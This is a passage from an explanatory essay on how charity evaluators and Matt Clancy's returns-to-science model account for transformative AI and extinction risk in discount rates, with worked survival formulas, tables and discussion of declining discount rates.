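Other assumptions probably matter more to the value of a pledge. In its 2020–2022 evaluation, Giving What We Can found that the average pledger's donations stayed level or rose over time. In a later evaluation, with new data and a different method, it found that they fell.

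### GiveWell's allowance for the unforeseen

GiveWell recommends programmes such as bed nets and vitamin A supplements. In an internal note, GiveWell (2020) added three parts to get a discount rate of 4% a year: 1.7 percentage points because people will be richer later, 0.9 because early gains can lead to further ones, and 1.4 for "temporal uncertainty", the chance that something unforeseen prevents the benefits.

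James Snowden, the main researcher, set the 1.4% by judgement. His examples were "major changes in economic structure, catastrophe, or political instability". The note does not mention AI. Caitlin McGugan, who gave a second opinion, favoured 6% for the total but considered 4% reasonable. They thought it would be hard to make further progress on the question.

Transformative AI would be a major change in economic structure. The forum post *GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines* (October 2022) therefore argued that 1.4% was much too low. It started from a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who gave transformative AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2040. Over 18 years, at a constant hazard, that comes to 3.8% a year. The post then added an allowance for other dangers and raised GiveWell's total rate to 7%, which cut the estimated cost-effectiveness of deworming charities by about 45%.

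The same calculation with newer forecasts also gives more than 1.4%. The LEAP experts' answers imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, or roughly 1.7% a year.

Commenters objected that these hazards measure the chance of AI arriving, not of extinction. If AI arrives and people survive, it might take years to affect the poorest countries, and a child saved from malaria today might live much longer thanks to AI. One commenter thought that life-saving programmes should be discounted only for extinction or global catastrophe. The author accepted that a slow effect on poor countries weakened the argument. If q, the chance that AI's arrival leads to extinction, is 5%, Cotra's 3.8% becomes an extinction hazard of 0.19%, well below GiveWell's 1.4%. GiveWell's allowance is therefore generous for extinction, though on either forecast it is too small if benefits are counted only until AI arrives.

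Leaving AI out of the discount matters more for some programmes than for others. Daniel Kokotajlo asked GiveWell how its recommendations would change if he cared only about the next five years, or discounted at about 10% a year. GiveWell replied that a 10% rate would lower the value of future earnings for all four of its top charities but probably wouldn't change the list. Much of the benefit from those charities comes from preventing deaths, which GiveWell did not discount at all in 2020. Deworming would look worse, because treated children earn more only once they grow up.

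### Evaluators that do include AI

Kudymowa and Hu asked other organisations about their discount rates. Some of the answers included AI:

| Evaluator | Allowance per year | How it treats AI |
|---|---|---|
| SoGive | 2.3% for catastrophes | A component, alongside nuclear weapons, geopolitical instability, pandemics and other risks |
| GiveWell | 1.4% for temporal uncertainty | Not named |
| Open Philanthropy, global health | 0.225%, beyond 25 years only | Included through Ord's 1 in 6 |
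| CEARCH | About 0.003%, plus 0.1% for unknown factors | Tan was sceptical in 2025 |
| Charity Entrepreneurship | None of its own | Uses GiveWell's 4% "in all cases" |

SoGive, a British charity evaluator, comes closest to an explicit AI term, but it attributes a share of a constant yearly rate to AI and sets no arrival date. Its 2.3% figure also covers events much less severe than extinction. SoGive published the figure but regarded it as highly uncertain.

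Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, described its annual rate of 0.225% as a rate for extinction, although Ord's 1 in 6 includes catastrophes that people survive. At that rate, the chance of catastrophe reaches 1 in 6 after about 81 years instead of Ord's 100. Open Philanthropy applied the rate only after 25 years, which leaves out a loss that would have reached about 5% of benefits in the 25th year.

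Kudymowa and Hu tentatively advised GiveWell to keep its 1.4% because they had found no strong reason to change it, though they had spent little time on it. They also recommended raising the total rate from 4% to 4.3%, mainly because they expected faster income growth. The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 (brief) of "A review of GiveWell's discount rate"* (2026) supports the change to 4.3% but notes "enormous uncertainty" about the parameters.

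### AI and the timing of grants

By 2026, AI had begun to influence what some global health funders did, but mostly not through the discount rate. In 2022, Tristan Cook had recommended in *Neartermists should consider AGI timelines in their spending* that funders discount slow-acting programmes for the arrival of AI and spend slightly faster. Cook observed in *Are AGI timelines ignored in EA work on other cause areas* that people working on other causes mostly ignored them. In the same discussion, someone who worked for the Against Malaria Foundation, which funds bed nets, wrote that AI timelines made no difference to their daily work.

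Coefficient Giving has since taken up both ideas to some extent. In July 2026, it halved the cost-effectiveness it requires of global health grants and named rapid AI progress as a secondary reason for spending faster. Mousa's call for proposals a month earlier invited work on how AI might change health and poverty. She acknowledged that global health philanthropy had historically assumed the future would be fairly continuous with the past. But she excluded projects mainly about extinction-level threats, which a separate fund covers.

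Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, gives two reasons for speeding up funding in the grantmaker's largest recent commitment to GiveWell, and AI is not one of them. More donors will probably arrive soon, so money goes further now, and charities need time to grow before they can use larger sums.

GiveWell's staff have had other worries. In *Growing Needs, Shrinking Aid*, a set of answers to donors' questions after a panel in December 2025, they discussed uncertainty about future cuts to foreign aid at length.

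### Reasons for a small number and reasons for no number

Tan's doubt about the danger is a reason to use a small number for AI extinction risk. Someone who thinks extinction by AI is very unlikely can enter 0.005% a year, or less, and see how little it changes the result. Leaving the term out gives almost the same answer for most health projects, but it hides the judgement from readers who disagree with it.

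A short horizon is a good practical reason for leaving AI out of the discount. Even the most worried group in the tournament, the general existential-risk experts, gave a median 4.75% chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100, or about 0.06% a year. That would reduce the value of benefits that arrive in 20 years by 1.2%, far less than the other errors in a typical estimate. The argument gets weaker as the horizon gets longer, and it fails for anyone who stops counting benefits when AI arrives.

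Some evaluators have no separate number for AI because they use a standard discount rate. This saves work, makes results comparable between organisations and prevents evaluators from choosing a rate that makes their own projects look better. For Charity Entrepreneurship, which starts new charities, consistency with GiveWell probably matters more than a better estimate of a small term. But a standard rate still includes a judgement about catastrophe, and the Treasury and GiveWell each made theirs without a specific estimate for AI.

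Dividing the work between departments has a similar effect. If one fund handles extinction risk from AI and another handles malaria, the malaria team may see no need to estimate that risk itself. But it still needs to know how likely extinction is, because the benefits of its work depend on people surviving.

AI might also lower other risks, for instance by speeding up vaccine development against an engineered pandemic. None of these evaluators gave this as a reason for excluding AI, and it would justify reducing the AI figure rather than omitting it. The reduction is also limited by the size of the other risks. On Ord's figures, even if AI eliminated all of them immediately, humanity would still face more risk than in a world without AI. With CEARCH's later discount of 0.003%, there is almost no other risk for AI to remove.

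The remaining possible reason is that the link between AI's arrival and extinction is uncertain. This could justify leaving out a number if any estimate would mislead, but no evaluator here relied on that argument. The economist Matt Clancy comes closer in his work on the returns to science. He stops his forecast once past trends are no longer a useful guide, but that is a reason to cut off the time horizon rather than to omit an estimate of AI risk.

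Evaluators would find it hard to argue consistently that AI risk is too uncertain to estimate, because they routinely put numbers on things they know little about. CEARCH guessed the chance that a nuclear war would kill everyone, and GiveWell used a rate on which its two researchers differed by two percentage points. The tournament's forecasts at least give a range, and even the superforecasters' confidence interval excludes zero, which is the figure an evaluator in effect uses by leaving AI out.

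## How can a model count transformative AI as the end of its forecast instead of a cause of extinction?

An analyst who uses a horizon cut-off ignores a project's effects after transformative AI arrives. This works if the project makes no difference to the world after that point. The value of that world is then the same with or without the project, so it cancels out when the analyst subtracts one total from the other.

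Matt Clancy used a version of this method in his 2023 report on the returns to science, revised in May 2024. AI accounts for most of his discount rate, but his main results don't depend on whether AI would kill anyone.

### Would faster science do more harm than good?

Clancy ran a programme at Open Philanthropy that funded ways to make science work better. Some of his colleagues worried that faster science would also bring forward the day when a few people could engineer a pandemic. Clancy calls the period after that day the "time of perils", a name he uses only for biological dangers. To see whether the worry is justified, he compares the world as it is with one in which all science stops for a year. The pause leaves people somewhat poorer and less healthy later on, but it also delays the time of perils by a year.

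He introduces the sums with a parent whose child will be born on the day the time of perils begins:

1. During the time of perils, everyone has an extra chance d of dying each year. An extra year of science means an extra year of peril. If the child dies, the grandchild is never born, so the expected loss is 2dU, where U is the value of one lifetime.
2. The benefits of science spread slowly, so only the grandchild gets them. A year of science makes that life about 0.125% better through higher income and 0.261% better through better health, or 0.386% in total.
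3. The parent is indifferent when 2dU = 0.00386U, which gives a d of about 0.19% a year.

If the new dangers would kill fewer than about 1 person in 500 each year, the parent should want the extra science. The full model is much more complicated, but its break-even point is close to this one.

### Why the world after AI cancels out

The full model adds up everyone's wellbeing in every future year. Clancy assumes that the world is now in an "epistemic regime", a period in which past trends remain a useful guide to a policy's effects. It stays in the regime from one year to the next with probability p, so the chance that the regime has lasted t years is p^t. Total expected wellbeing is

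V = Σ [ p^t × n(t) × u(t) + (1 − p^t) × n̂(t) × û(t) ]

where n(t) is the number of people alive in year t and u(t) is the wellbeing of each. The versions with hats are the same quantities for a world that has left the regime. Clancy doesn't try to estimate them. He assumes that a pause in science would change neither their values nor the chance of leaving, so the second term is identical in both scenarios.

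Suppose p is 0.98 and a policy would raise the world's wellbeing in year 35 from 100 units to 110 if the regime has lasted until then. The chance that it has lasted is 0.98^35, or 49%. If it has ended, the policy makes no difference, since wellbeing is 0 if everyone is dead and might be 1,000 if AI has made everyone rich. Either way, the policy's expected benefit is 49% of 10 units, or 4.9.

Clancy's model can therefore treat explosive economic growth from AI and extinction by AI as the same kind of event, one that ends the forecast. His other examples include nuclear war, a climate tipping point, and a gradual loss of any ability to tell what a policy is doing. Such an event also ends the time of perils. In his 2024 forum post, *Report on the Desirability of Science Given New Biotech Risks*, he explains that delaying the perils is worthwhile because a world that puts them off has some chance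 of never going through them.

In effect, p discounts future benefits at a rate of 1 − p a year, which is like ending the forecast at an uncertain date. Clancy cites GiveWell's allowance for temporal uncertainty as close in spirit. GiveWell's allowance covers events that stop the benefits, but Clancy's also covers events after which the benefits might continue but nobody can estimate them.

### Where the 2% a year comes from

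Clancy sets p at 0.98, so the world has a 2% chance of leaving the regime each year and stays in it for 50 years on average. He gets there by adding three rates:

| Way out of the regime | Chance per year | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI | 1.6% | Open Philanthropy panellists' forecasts for AGI |
| Extinction from other causes | 0.08% | Ord's estimates, without AI |
| A major economic break | 0.3% | About one such break since 1700 |

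The panellists judged an essay contest about AI, and their estimates of the chance of AGI by 2043 ranged from about 10% to about 45%. The midpoint is 27.5%, or 1.6% a year over 20 years. AI thus accounts for about four-fifths of the discount rate. Clancy uses only the non-AI part of Ord's 1 in 6, so the 1.6% already includes any extinction that AI causes, along with every other result of its arrival.

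Clancy also used forecasts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Superforecasters gave a median 2.75% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, which he treats as a sign of transformative AI. He calculated a 0.9% chance of extinction by causes other than engineered pandemics from their other answers. Explosive growth and extinction are opposite outcomes for humanity, but either would end the current regime, so he added the two to get a 3.65% chance of leaving it by 2100, or about 0.05% a year. The tournament's experts gave higher numbers, and the most pessimistic version of the calculation comes to 0.7% a year.

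Clancy thought these rates were too low, partly because the world could change in ways the tournament didn't ask about. In a podcast interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, the host objected that Clancy's 2% seemed too high, since the world hasn't changed fundamentally every 50 years. Clancy agreed about the past but expected the future to be stranger. He conceded that someone else might choose 5%.

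More recent forecasts give mixed support to his choice. The LEAP experts' answers about AGI imply a yearly hazard of 1.7% to 2.7% in each period from now to 2100, so a constant rate of about 2% fits them well. The Metaculus forecast for general AI, which uses an easier test, implies about 13% a year over the next decade.

### What a year of science is worth

A scientific discovery takes about 20 years to become a technology in a rich country. Clancy estimates the technology takes another 54 years to reach the average person in the world, so the harm from a pause today would start 74 years from now. Technology normally raises incomes by 1% a year, and he assumes the pause would remove a quarter of one year's gain, along with about seven months of progress in health.

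The estimate of harm comes from the tournament's forecasts of engineered pandemics. The median superforecaster gave a 4% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median biosecurity expert gave 10.25%, but there were only 14 of these experts.

Someone who expects AI to transform the world by 2060 might give a low pandemic forecast for 2100 only because the dangerous period would be short. Clancy wants the risk in a world without such a change, so he divides each group's forecast by the probability it assigns to no such change. This raises the experts' figure to 14.6% and the superforecasters' only slightly, to 4.2%.

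He then calculates how much deadlier each year becomes once the time of perils starts, in about 2038. The superforecasters' answers imply an extra 0.0021% chance of death per person per year, equivalent to an extra pandemic every 48 years as deadly as Covid-19 was in 2021. The experts' answers imply an extra 0.0385%, or one such pandemic every two and a half years.

Clancy expresses the results as multiples of a benchmark, the good done by giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. These are the results from the version of the model he prefers, in which health gains slow down over time:

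| Pandemic forecast | Extra yearly chance of death | Good done per dollar spent on science |
|---|---|---|
| No new danger | 0 | 69 times the benchmark |
| Superforecasters | 0.0021% | 68 times |
| Biosecurity experts | 0.0385% | 48 times |
| Break-even | 0.13% | 0 |

Clancy usually rounds the return to 60 or 70. At the break-even point, new pandemics would kill people every year at a higher rate than Covid-19 did in 2021, and both groups' median forecasts are far below that. In a simpler version of the model, where science permanently speeds up population growth, the returns are four to five times as high but the break-even risk is only slightly higher, at 0.15%.

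The size of the return is much less certain than its sign. Clancy's forum post gives a return of 220 times the benchmark, a figure from an earlier version of the report. He told 80,000 Hours that he had since allowed for the slow spread of technology between countries.

That long delay also makes the result sensitive to AI's arrival date. Most of the harm from faster science would begin in about 15 years, when there is a 74% chance that the world is still in the regime, while the benefits begin after 74 years, when the chance is 22%. If the chance of leaving were 5% a year instead of 2%, these figures would fall to 46% and 2%, so the benefits would shrink far more than the harm. Rough arithmetic with Clancy's inputs suggests that faster science would then do net harm on the experts' pandemic forecasts. At the 13% a year implied by Metaculus, it would do net harm even on the superforecasters'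 forecasts. An early date for AI therefore strengthens the case for a pause in this model, even if AI is certain to be harmless. Clancy recognised this effect and called his 2% conservative, since the tournament's lower rates would have made faster science look better.

### When a pandemic could kill everyone

The cancelling argument fails if faster science can cause human extinction. An engineered pandemic that killed everyone would also prevent AI from arriving, so the world after the exit would no longer be the same in both scenarios. Clancy deals with this by subtracting a term from the value of a year of science:

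dₓ × (1 − p) / (1 − p(1 − dₓ)) × E[V*]

Here dₓ is the yearly chance of extinction by engineered pandemic during the time of perils, and E[V*] is the expected value of the future after the world leaves it. Because dₓ is tiny, the fraction in the middle is close to 1, so an extra year of peril reduces expected value by roughly dₓ × E[V*].

Nobody knows how much the future beyond the exit is worth, so Clancy calculates how much it would have to be worth for a pause to be better. On the experts' forecasts, a year of science is worth about 0.021 years of the whole world's present wellbeing, or about eight days. The same forecasts put dₓ at 1 in 4,375. Dividing the gain by the risk, with the small correction from the fraction, gives about 95 years. On these forecasts, a pause is therefore better if the future beyond the exit is worth more than about 95 years of life as it is now. The superforecasters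 put dₓ at 1 in 625,000, which raises the threshold to about 19,000 years. With the simpler health model, the threshold is about 470 years on the experts' forecasts and 91,000 years on the superforecasters'.

To decide whether 95 years is a lot, Clancy imagines a future like the present, with a constant population and incomes that grow by 1% a year. That future would be worth 95 years of present wellbeing at a discount rate of 1.4% and 19,000 years at 0.05%. A rate of 1.4% is well within the range that economists use, so the experts' forecasts would justify a pause on fairly ordinary assumptions.

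E[V*] depends on q because it includes worlds in which AI kills everyone, but knowing q would rarely change whether a pause is better. Suppose AI is the only way out of the regime and a good outcome has a fixed value. On the experts' forecasts, for a pause to be better, that outcome has to be worth 95 years if q is zero, 100 if q is 5%, and 190 if q is 50%. Estimates of the future's value differ by far more than that.

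Clancy thinks there is about a 75% chance that the superforecasters are closer to the truth than the experts in the tournament. One reason is that the people most worried about AI were also pessimistic about natural disasters such as asteroid strikes. Another is that biosecurity experts and futurists seem to have overestimated the number of biological attacks from 2013 to 2022. Their median estimates added up to nearly three, and there seems to have been one. If the experts in the tournament are right, he sees a 50% chance that it is too late for a pause to delay the perils, and a 50% chance that faster science would find defences soon enough to reduce the risk. Multiplying the 25% chance that the experts are right by 50% twice gives about a 6% chance that faster science is not worth the risk of extinction. He declined to combine that 6% with a value for the future because he distrusts models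 that reach far beyond experience.

### Objections to a constant discount rate

Several people who commented on *Report on the Desirability of Science Given New Biotech Risks* thought a constant discount rate led to absurd conclusions. At 2% a year, a life 10,000 years from now counts for about 1/10^88 as much as a life today. One commenter pointed out that people living 10,000 years ago could have used the same reasoning to prefer a slightly better meal to the existence of modern civilisation. Another doubted that uncertainty keeps growing at a steady rate, since we are hardly more uncertain about the year 1,000,010 than about the year 1,000,000.

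The critics suggested a rate that falls over time, perhaps from 1% in the next few years to 0.01% after some centuries. A good argument for this is that when an analyst doesn't know the right rate, the lower possible rates come to dominate the average in the distant future, as in the earlier example of a hazard that might be 0.2% or zero.

Others defended the constant rate as a simple way to represent uncertainty that grows further into the future. They noted that people 10,000 years ago could not have known which of their choices would help or harm us, and that without any discount the sum might be infinite.

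Clancy gave 80,000 Hours a similar defence. He discounts effects on future people because "we have no idea if what we will do will help or hurt", not because he thinks they matter less. He treats extinction differently because its long-term effect is predictable: "a billion years from now, we'll still be extinct". His extended model therefore has a separate branch for extinction, to which the 2% rate doesn't apply.

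That answers the example of the meal, since a choice that ended civilisation would belong in the separate branch. But the disagreement then becomes about how much the future is worth. One critic thought even 100,000 years of present wellbeing was an easy threshold to pass, because a civilisation that settled space might have thousands of times today's population. Clancy accepts the logic and notes in his report that even a one in a trillion chance of settling the galaxy could outweigh everything else in the calculation, if the analyst doesn't discount it.

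He is also unsure that p is constant. He prefers the version of the model with slowing health gains partly because it depends less on the distant future, where an error in p would matter most.

### Could faster science change what AI does?

Another commenter asked why Clancy had modelled biological dangers and not AI, when the tournament's participants considered AI the greater risk. Clancy told 80,000 Hours that the life sciences make up a large part of science, whereas AI progress is "not primarily driven by academic science" and depends more on companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. If he is right, a year without academic science would hardly delay AI, so the AI exit would be about equally likely with or without that year and does cancel out of the comparison.

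His own estimate that discoveries take 20 years to become technology gives this some support. A discovery made today would typically lead to new technology in the mid-2040s, too late to affect AI that arrives in the 2030s. But 20 years is an average across fields, and the delay may be much shorter in computing.

But in the same interview, Clancy gave an example of how hard it is to foresee where research will lead. Video games created demand for chips that do many calculations at once, and the internet put a vast amount of text in one place. Both seemed harmless, and together they made large language models possible. The example also makes it hard to be sure that any broad increase in research would leave AI unaffected.

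If faster science brought AI forward by a year, the model would cover one less year in which trends are informative, followed by one more year of a world whose value it does not estimate. The model therefore could not be used to judge whether the change was good or bad overall. The change would be clearly harmful if safety researchers needed that year, because q would rise.

Science could also change how AI turns out without changing when it arrives, for instance if academics discovered a better way to control it. Even a tiny effect would matter. With the superforecasters' pandemic forecasts, a year of science is worth about 0.03 years of the world's present wellbeing in the model. If a good outcome from AI is worth 1,000 years of that wellbeing, a change of 3 in 100,000 in the chance of that outcome is worth as much as all the benefits and harms the main model counts. No one could detect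 such a small effect, or say with confidence whether it would be positive or negative.

Clancy proposes pursuing faster science and lower risk as separate goals, with separate grants, which is sensible for a funder that can pay for both. But the model assumes that the effects of science on AI cancel out, and funding the goals separately doesn't justify that assumption. It is probably the weakest part of the model for a project as broad as speeding up all of science. The assumption is much safer for a salt tax, which has no obvious way of influencing AI.

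But the people a salt tax saves may live long after AI arrives, the same problem that commenters pointed out for malaria programmes. A cut-off counts only the years before AI, as if the tax had no effect on who is alive later. Clancy's main model makes the same simplification about people who die in pandemics before AI arrives. This simplification matters less for the benefits of science, because most of them come so late that AI will probably have arrived first.

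## How do the sums change when AI risk is left out, spread over a century or tied to an arrival date?

When a programme's benefits last 30 years, the way an analyst models AI can change their estimated total by a factor of three. The analyst's assumptions about life after AI arrives account for most of that difference, much more than the chance that AI kills everyone.

### The survival formula

In any future year t, one of three things is true about transformative AI:

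1. It has not arrived. The chance of this is 1 − F(t).
2. It has arrived and people have survived it. The chance is F(t) × (1 − q).
3. It has arrived and killed everyone. The chance is F(t) × q.

People are alive in the first two cases, whose chances add up to 1 − q·F(t). Other dangers enter through the factor (1 − M)^t from Growiec and Prettner, where M now stands for the yearly extinction risk from everything except AI. If AI and the other dangers are independent, the chance that humanity is alive in year t is

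S(t) = (1 − M)^t × (1 − q·F(t))

The LEAP experts' answers imply that F is about 40% by 2050, which is 24 years away. If q is 5%, and Ord's 0.077% a year for the other dangers is treated as entirely extinction risk, the chance of surviving to 2050 is 0.982 × 0.98, or about 96%. AI and the other dangers each account for about half of the remaining 4%.

Leaving AI out sets q to zero, so the second factor is 1 for every arrival forecast. An analyst who drops AI only because the dates look unreliable therefore also sets the chance of extinction from AI to zero.

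The formula makes one large simplification by assuming that extinction, if it comes, follows arrival immediately. This may be close enough in a model with yearly steps. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a dangerous period of 18 months, which is the AI Futures Project's estimate of the time from the Automated Coder to AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all mental work.

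But the danger could also continue for as long as the technology exists. In one version of the model in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), the yearly hazard rises with the logarithm of consumption, so exponential economic growth raises the hazard by the same amount every year. By contrast, McAleese (2022) suggests in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* that a superintelligent AI with good goals could prevent all later catastrophes. In that case, M should also fall to zero after arrival. Setting M to zero makes little difference over a few decades, since M removes only about 2% of the benefits in year 30.

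### Thirty years of benefits

Suppose a programme yields 1 unit of benefit a year for 30 years, AI arrives just after year 10, and there are no other risks.

With AI left out, the total is 30 units. Spreading a 10% risk evenly over a century, at 0.105% a year, lowers it to about 29.5. With an explicit AI term and q at 10%, the first ten units count in full and the other 20 count for 0.9 each, which makes 28. Raising q to 50% lowers the total to 20. Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* uses a horizon cut-off, which leaves only the first ten units. An analyst who is certain that AI will kill everyone, with q at 100%, would get the same total, even if the cut-off was chosen for reasons unrelated to extinction.

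The arrival year is unknown, but this makes the calculation only slightly harder. A is the expected number of programme years after arrival, which equals the sum of F(t) over the 30 years. The total is 30 − q × A with an AI term and 30 − A with a cut-off. If AI is certain to arrive at the end of year 10, A is 20.

The value of A varies widely between forecasts. For a programme that starts in 2027, drawing straight lines between the LEAP experts' implied probabilities for 2039, 2050 and 2065 gives an A of about 7.5. If the 13% yearly hazard from the Metaculus forecast continued for all 30 years, A would be about 23.4.

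| Treatment of AI | Arrival after year 10 | LEAP experts' dates | Metaculus hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 10% century risk, spread evenly | 29.5 | 29.5 | 29.5 |
| Explicit term, q = 10% | 28 | 29.3 | 27.7 |
| Explicit term, q = 50% | 20 | 26.3 | 18.3 |
| Horizon cut-off | 10 | 22.5 | 6.6 |

The arrival forecast matters far more to an analyst who uses a cut-off than to one who sets q at 10%. Switching from the LEAP dates to the Metaculus hazard cuts the first analyst's total by about 70% and the second's by only 5%. Even large disagreements about dates therefore matter little to an analyst who thinks extinction unlikely and expects the programme to keep working after AI arrives.

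Spreading the risk evenly over the century leaves out the arrival date. In Nick Bostrom's terms, which McAleese adopts, this makes AI a state risk, which builds up for as long as the world stays vulnerable, rather than a step risk, which comes with a single event. Only about 3 of the 10 percentage points of risk then fall within the programme's 30 years.

Tying the same risk to an arrival date puts more of it earlier in the century. The LEAP experts gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100, so q must be 12.5% to produce a 10% chance of extinction by then. With their dates, the programme loses 0.9 units, about twice the 0.5 it loses under the even spread. With the Metaculus hazard, AI is almost certain to arrive this century, so q is 10% and the loss is 2.3 units. In both cases, the chance of extinction by the end of the century is about the same as under the even spread, and only the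 timing differs.

The assumption that extinction comes at once matters about as much. Suppose AI arrives after year 10 and then brings a 1% chance of extinction every year, with no extra risk on arrival. The programme's total is 28.0, the same as with a q of 10%. But the chance of extinction reaches 18% by year 30 and keeps rising, so an analyst who fitted q to the 30-year total would badly underestimate the losses of a longer programme.

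### What a year after arrival is worth

The explicit term in the table assumes that the programme goes on helping people exactly as before if they survive AI's arrival, while the cut-off counts nothing after arrival. Most real programmes probably fall between the two.

Let v be the value of a programme year after arrival, given that people survive, as a fraction of its value today. If AI arrives at the end of year 10, the total is 10 + 20 × (1 − q) × v. When q is 10% and v is 1, the total is 28. Halving v lowers it to 19, while doubling q to 20% lowers it only to 26. With v still at 1, q would have to rise to 55% to bring the total down to 19.

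We can estimate v for a programme that raises incomes. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) divides the future after AI into two branches. In one, "unaligned" AI causes extinction. In the other, AI with human values makes the world economy grow by more than 30% a year, about ten times the current rate. After 20 years of 30% growth, the economy would be 190 times larger.

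Suppose the people the programme helps share fully in this growth, and that an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who is twice as rich. A dollar given one year after arrival is worth 77% of a dollar today, and one given 20 years after arrival is worth about 0.5%. The 20 years after arrival add up to 3.3 units instead of 20, so the programme's total is 13.3 if q is zero and 11.7 if q is 50%. Growth removes more than half the programme's value, and a 50% chance of extinction removes only another 1.6 units.

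An economic boom and an extinction therefore have similar financial effects. Chow and colleagues also find that the prospect of either should raise long-term interest rates, because people have little reason to save if they expect to become very rich or to die.

A cut-off is therefore a fair approximation for cash transfers if the poor share in an AI boom, which is very uncertain. It is much worse for health, where v could be almost zero if AI brings a cheap cure and above 1 if AI lengthens the lives of the people saved. Even varying v only from 0 to 1 gives totals from 10 to 28 when q is 10%, while varying q across its whole range, from zero to 10%, changes the total by 2 units when v is 1.

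For medium-term benefits, an analyst with limited time should therefore usually work on v before refining q. This doesn't apply to a programme that ends before AI is likely to arrive, since neither number affects it much, or to one meant to reduce q.

### Why only the mean of q counts for a single event

Estimates of q vary widely, but that spread alone does not change the expected total. The total, 30 − q × A, is linear in q, so averaging it over the possible values of q gives the same result as setting q to its mean.

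With arrival after year 10, a q of 5% gives a total of 29. The total is also 29 for an analyst who thinks q is equally likely to be zero or 10%, and for one who thinks q has a 90% chance of being zero and a 10% chance of being 50%. A Monte Carlo simulation would give each of these analysts a different spread of results but the same average.

This holds only for averages, and only if q is independent of the arrival date and of the programme's value. Estimating how likely a programme is to pass a cost-effectiveness threshold still requires the whole distribution.

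Width does matter if the range is skewed and the analyst sets its middle by the median. People often give estimates of small probabilities as factors, such as "1%, give or take a factor of ten". The usual way to model this is a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve, so that ten times the median is as likely as a tenth of it. If the median is 1% and the 90% range runs from 0.1% to 10%, the mean is near 2.7%:

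1. The top of the range is ten times the median, and for a bell curve it lies 1.645 standard deviations above the middle. The standard deviation of the logarithm, σ, is therefore ln(10)/1.645, or 1.40.
2. The mean of a lognormal distribution is the median multiplied by e^(σ²/2), which here is 2.66.

About three-quarters of the possible values are below this mean. In the 30-year example, the programme would lose 0.2 units with the median and 0.5 with the mean.

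A wider range raises the mean further, even if the median stays the same. If the median is still 1% but the range runs from 0.01% to 100%, the mean rises to about 11%, even after capping every value at 100%. Nearly all of the increase comes from the top of the distribution, where the analyst knows least, so the upper limit deserves more care than the median.

Real answers are skewed in the same way, as the gap between the AI researchers' mean and median showed. The mean is the right figure to use in the sum if every respondent is equally likely to be right. But the few respondents who are nearly sure of doom strongly influence the mean, and an analyst might reasonably doubt that they are as likely to be right as everyone else.

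### Why the average misleads for a yearly hazard

When a danger recurs every year, the chance of surviving it does not fall in a straight line as the yearly risk rises. This is why the average was misleading in the earlier example of a hazard that might be 0.2% or zero. Suppose an analyst thinks the yearly risk of extinction is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1%. Humanity's chance of surviving 500 years is 95.1% at the lower rate and 0.7% at the higher one, or about 48% overall. At the average rate of 0.505%, it would be only 8%.

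Using the average rate causes only a small error over short periods. After 30 years, it gives an 85.9% chance of survival, compared with the correct figure of 86.8%. The error hardly matters when assessing a salt tax or a vaccine programme, but it is very important for anyone who values the next thousand years.

The economist Martin Weitzman proved a general version of this for interest rates in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate* (1998). In the paper, each possible future economy has its own long-run rate, and nobody yet knows which economy will come about. Weitzman argued that an analyst should average the discount factors instead of the rates. The discount factors for high rates shrink so quickly that they soon add almost nothing to the average, and the lowest possible rate eventually determines the result.

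Gollier and Weitzman (2009), in *How Should the Distant Future Be Discounted when Discount Rates are Uncertain?*, write the effective rate for year t as

R(t) = −(1/t) × ln( Σ pᵢ × e^(−rᵢt) )

where each possible rate rᵢ has probability pᵢ. It starts at the average and falls towards the minimum. With equal odds of 0.01% and 1%, the effective rate is 0.5% for next year, 0.39% over a century, 0.15% over 500 years and 0.08% over a thousand.

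Christian Gollier had earlier reached the opposite conclusion, that the effective rate rises towards the highest possible one, with an argument that seemed just as good. Weitzman converted a project's costs and benefits into today's money, while Gollier carried them forward to year t. Their joint paper resolves the puzzle by adjusting for how much people would value extra consumption in each possible economy. Both methods then give the same declining rate. The puzzle doesn't arise for extinction, because the chance of being alive in 500 years is the average of the chances under each possible hazard.

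The shape of the uncertainty affects how quickly the effective rate falls. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) uses a result Peter Sozou published in 1998. If the possible hazards follow an exponential distribution, in which low rates are the most likely and higher ones are steadily rarer, the chance of survival to year t is 1/(1 + kt), where k is the average hazard. With k at 0.505%, humanity would have a 28% chance of lasting 500 years, which is lower than 48% but more than three times the chance under a constant hazard of 0.505%.

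A constant average rate misleads because it ignores what people would learn from surviving. In the two-rate example, people still alive after 500 years should be 99% sure that they live in the low-risk world. The forum post *A nuclear war forecast is not a coin flip* makes the same point about forecasts of nuclear war. A fixed risk of 5% a year gives a 0.6% chance of avoiding war for a century, but if 5% is only a first estimate, lowered as peaceful years pass, the chance is 17%. With more realistic inputs, the post puts the chance of war within a century at 76% for a fixed rate and 57% for an uncertain one.

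All this depends on the true rate persisting from year to year. If the yearly hazard instead switched at random between 0.01% and 1% each year, the average rate would give the correct chance of lasting 500 years, which is 8%. Gollier and Weitzman also require at least part of the uncertainty about the rate to be permanent. For AI, such lasting uncertainty seems plausible if the question is whether the technology can be made safe at all, and less plausible if the danger depends on which companies and governments are in charge at the time.

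Weitzman's result also applies to a horizon cut-off, even if the cut-off involves no deaths. An analyst who uses Clancy's constant 2% a year would count 22.3 of the programme's 30 units, and one who uses 13% would count 6.6. Someone who can't decide between the two rates should average the two totals, which gives 14.4. Averaging the rates to 7.5% a year gives only 11.1, which undervalues the programme by almost a quarter.

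### When early arrival is also more dangerous

So far q has not depended on when AI arrives. If people need time to learn how to make AI safe, an early arrival is more dangerous than a late one, and the mean of q is no longer enough to calculate the risk.

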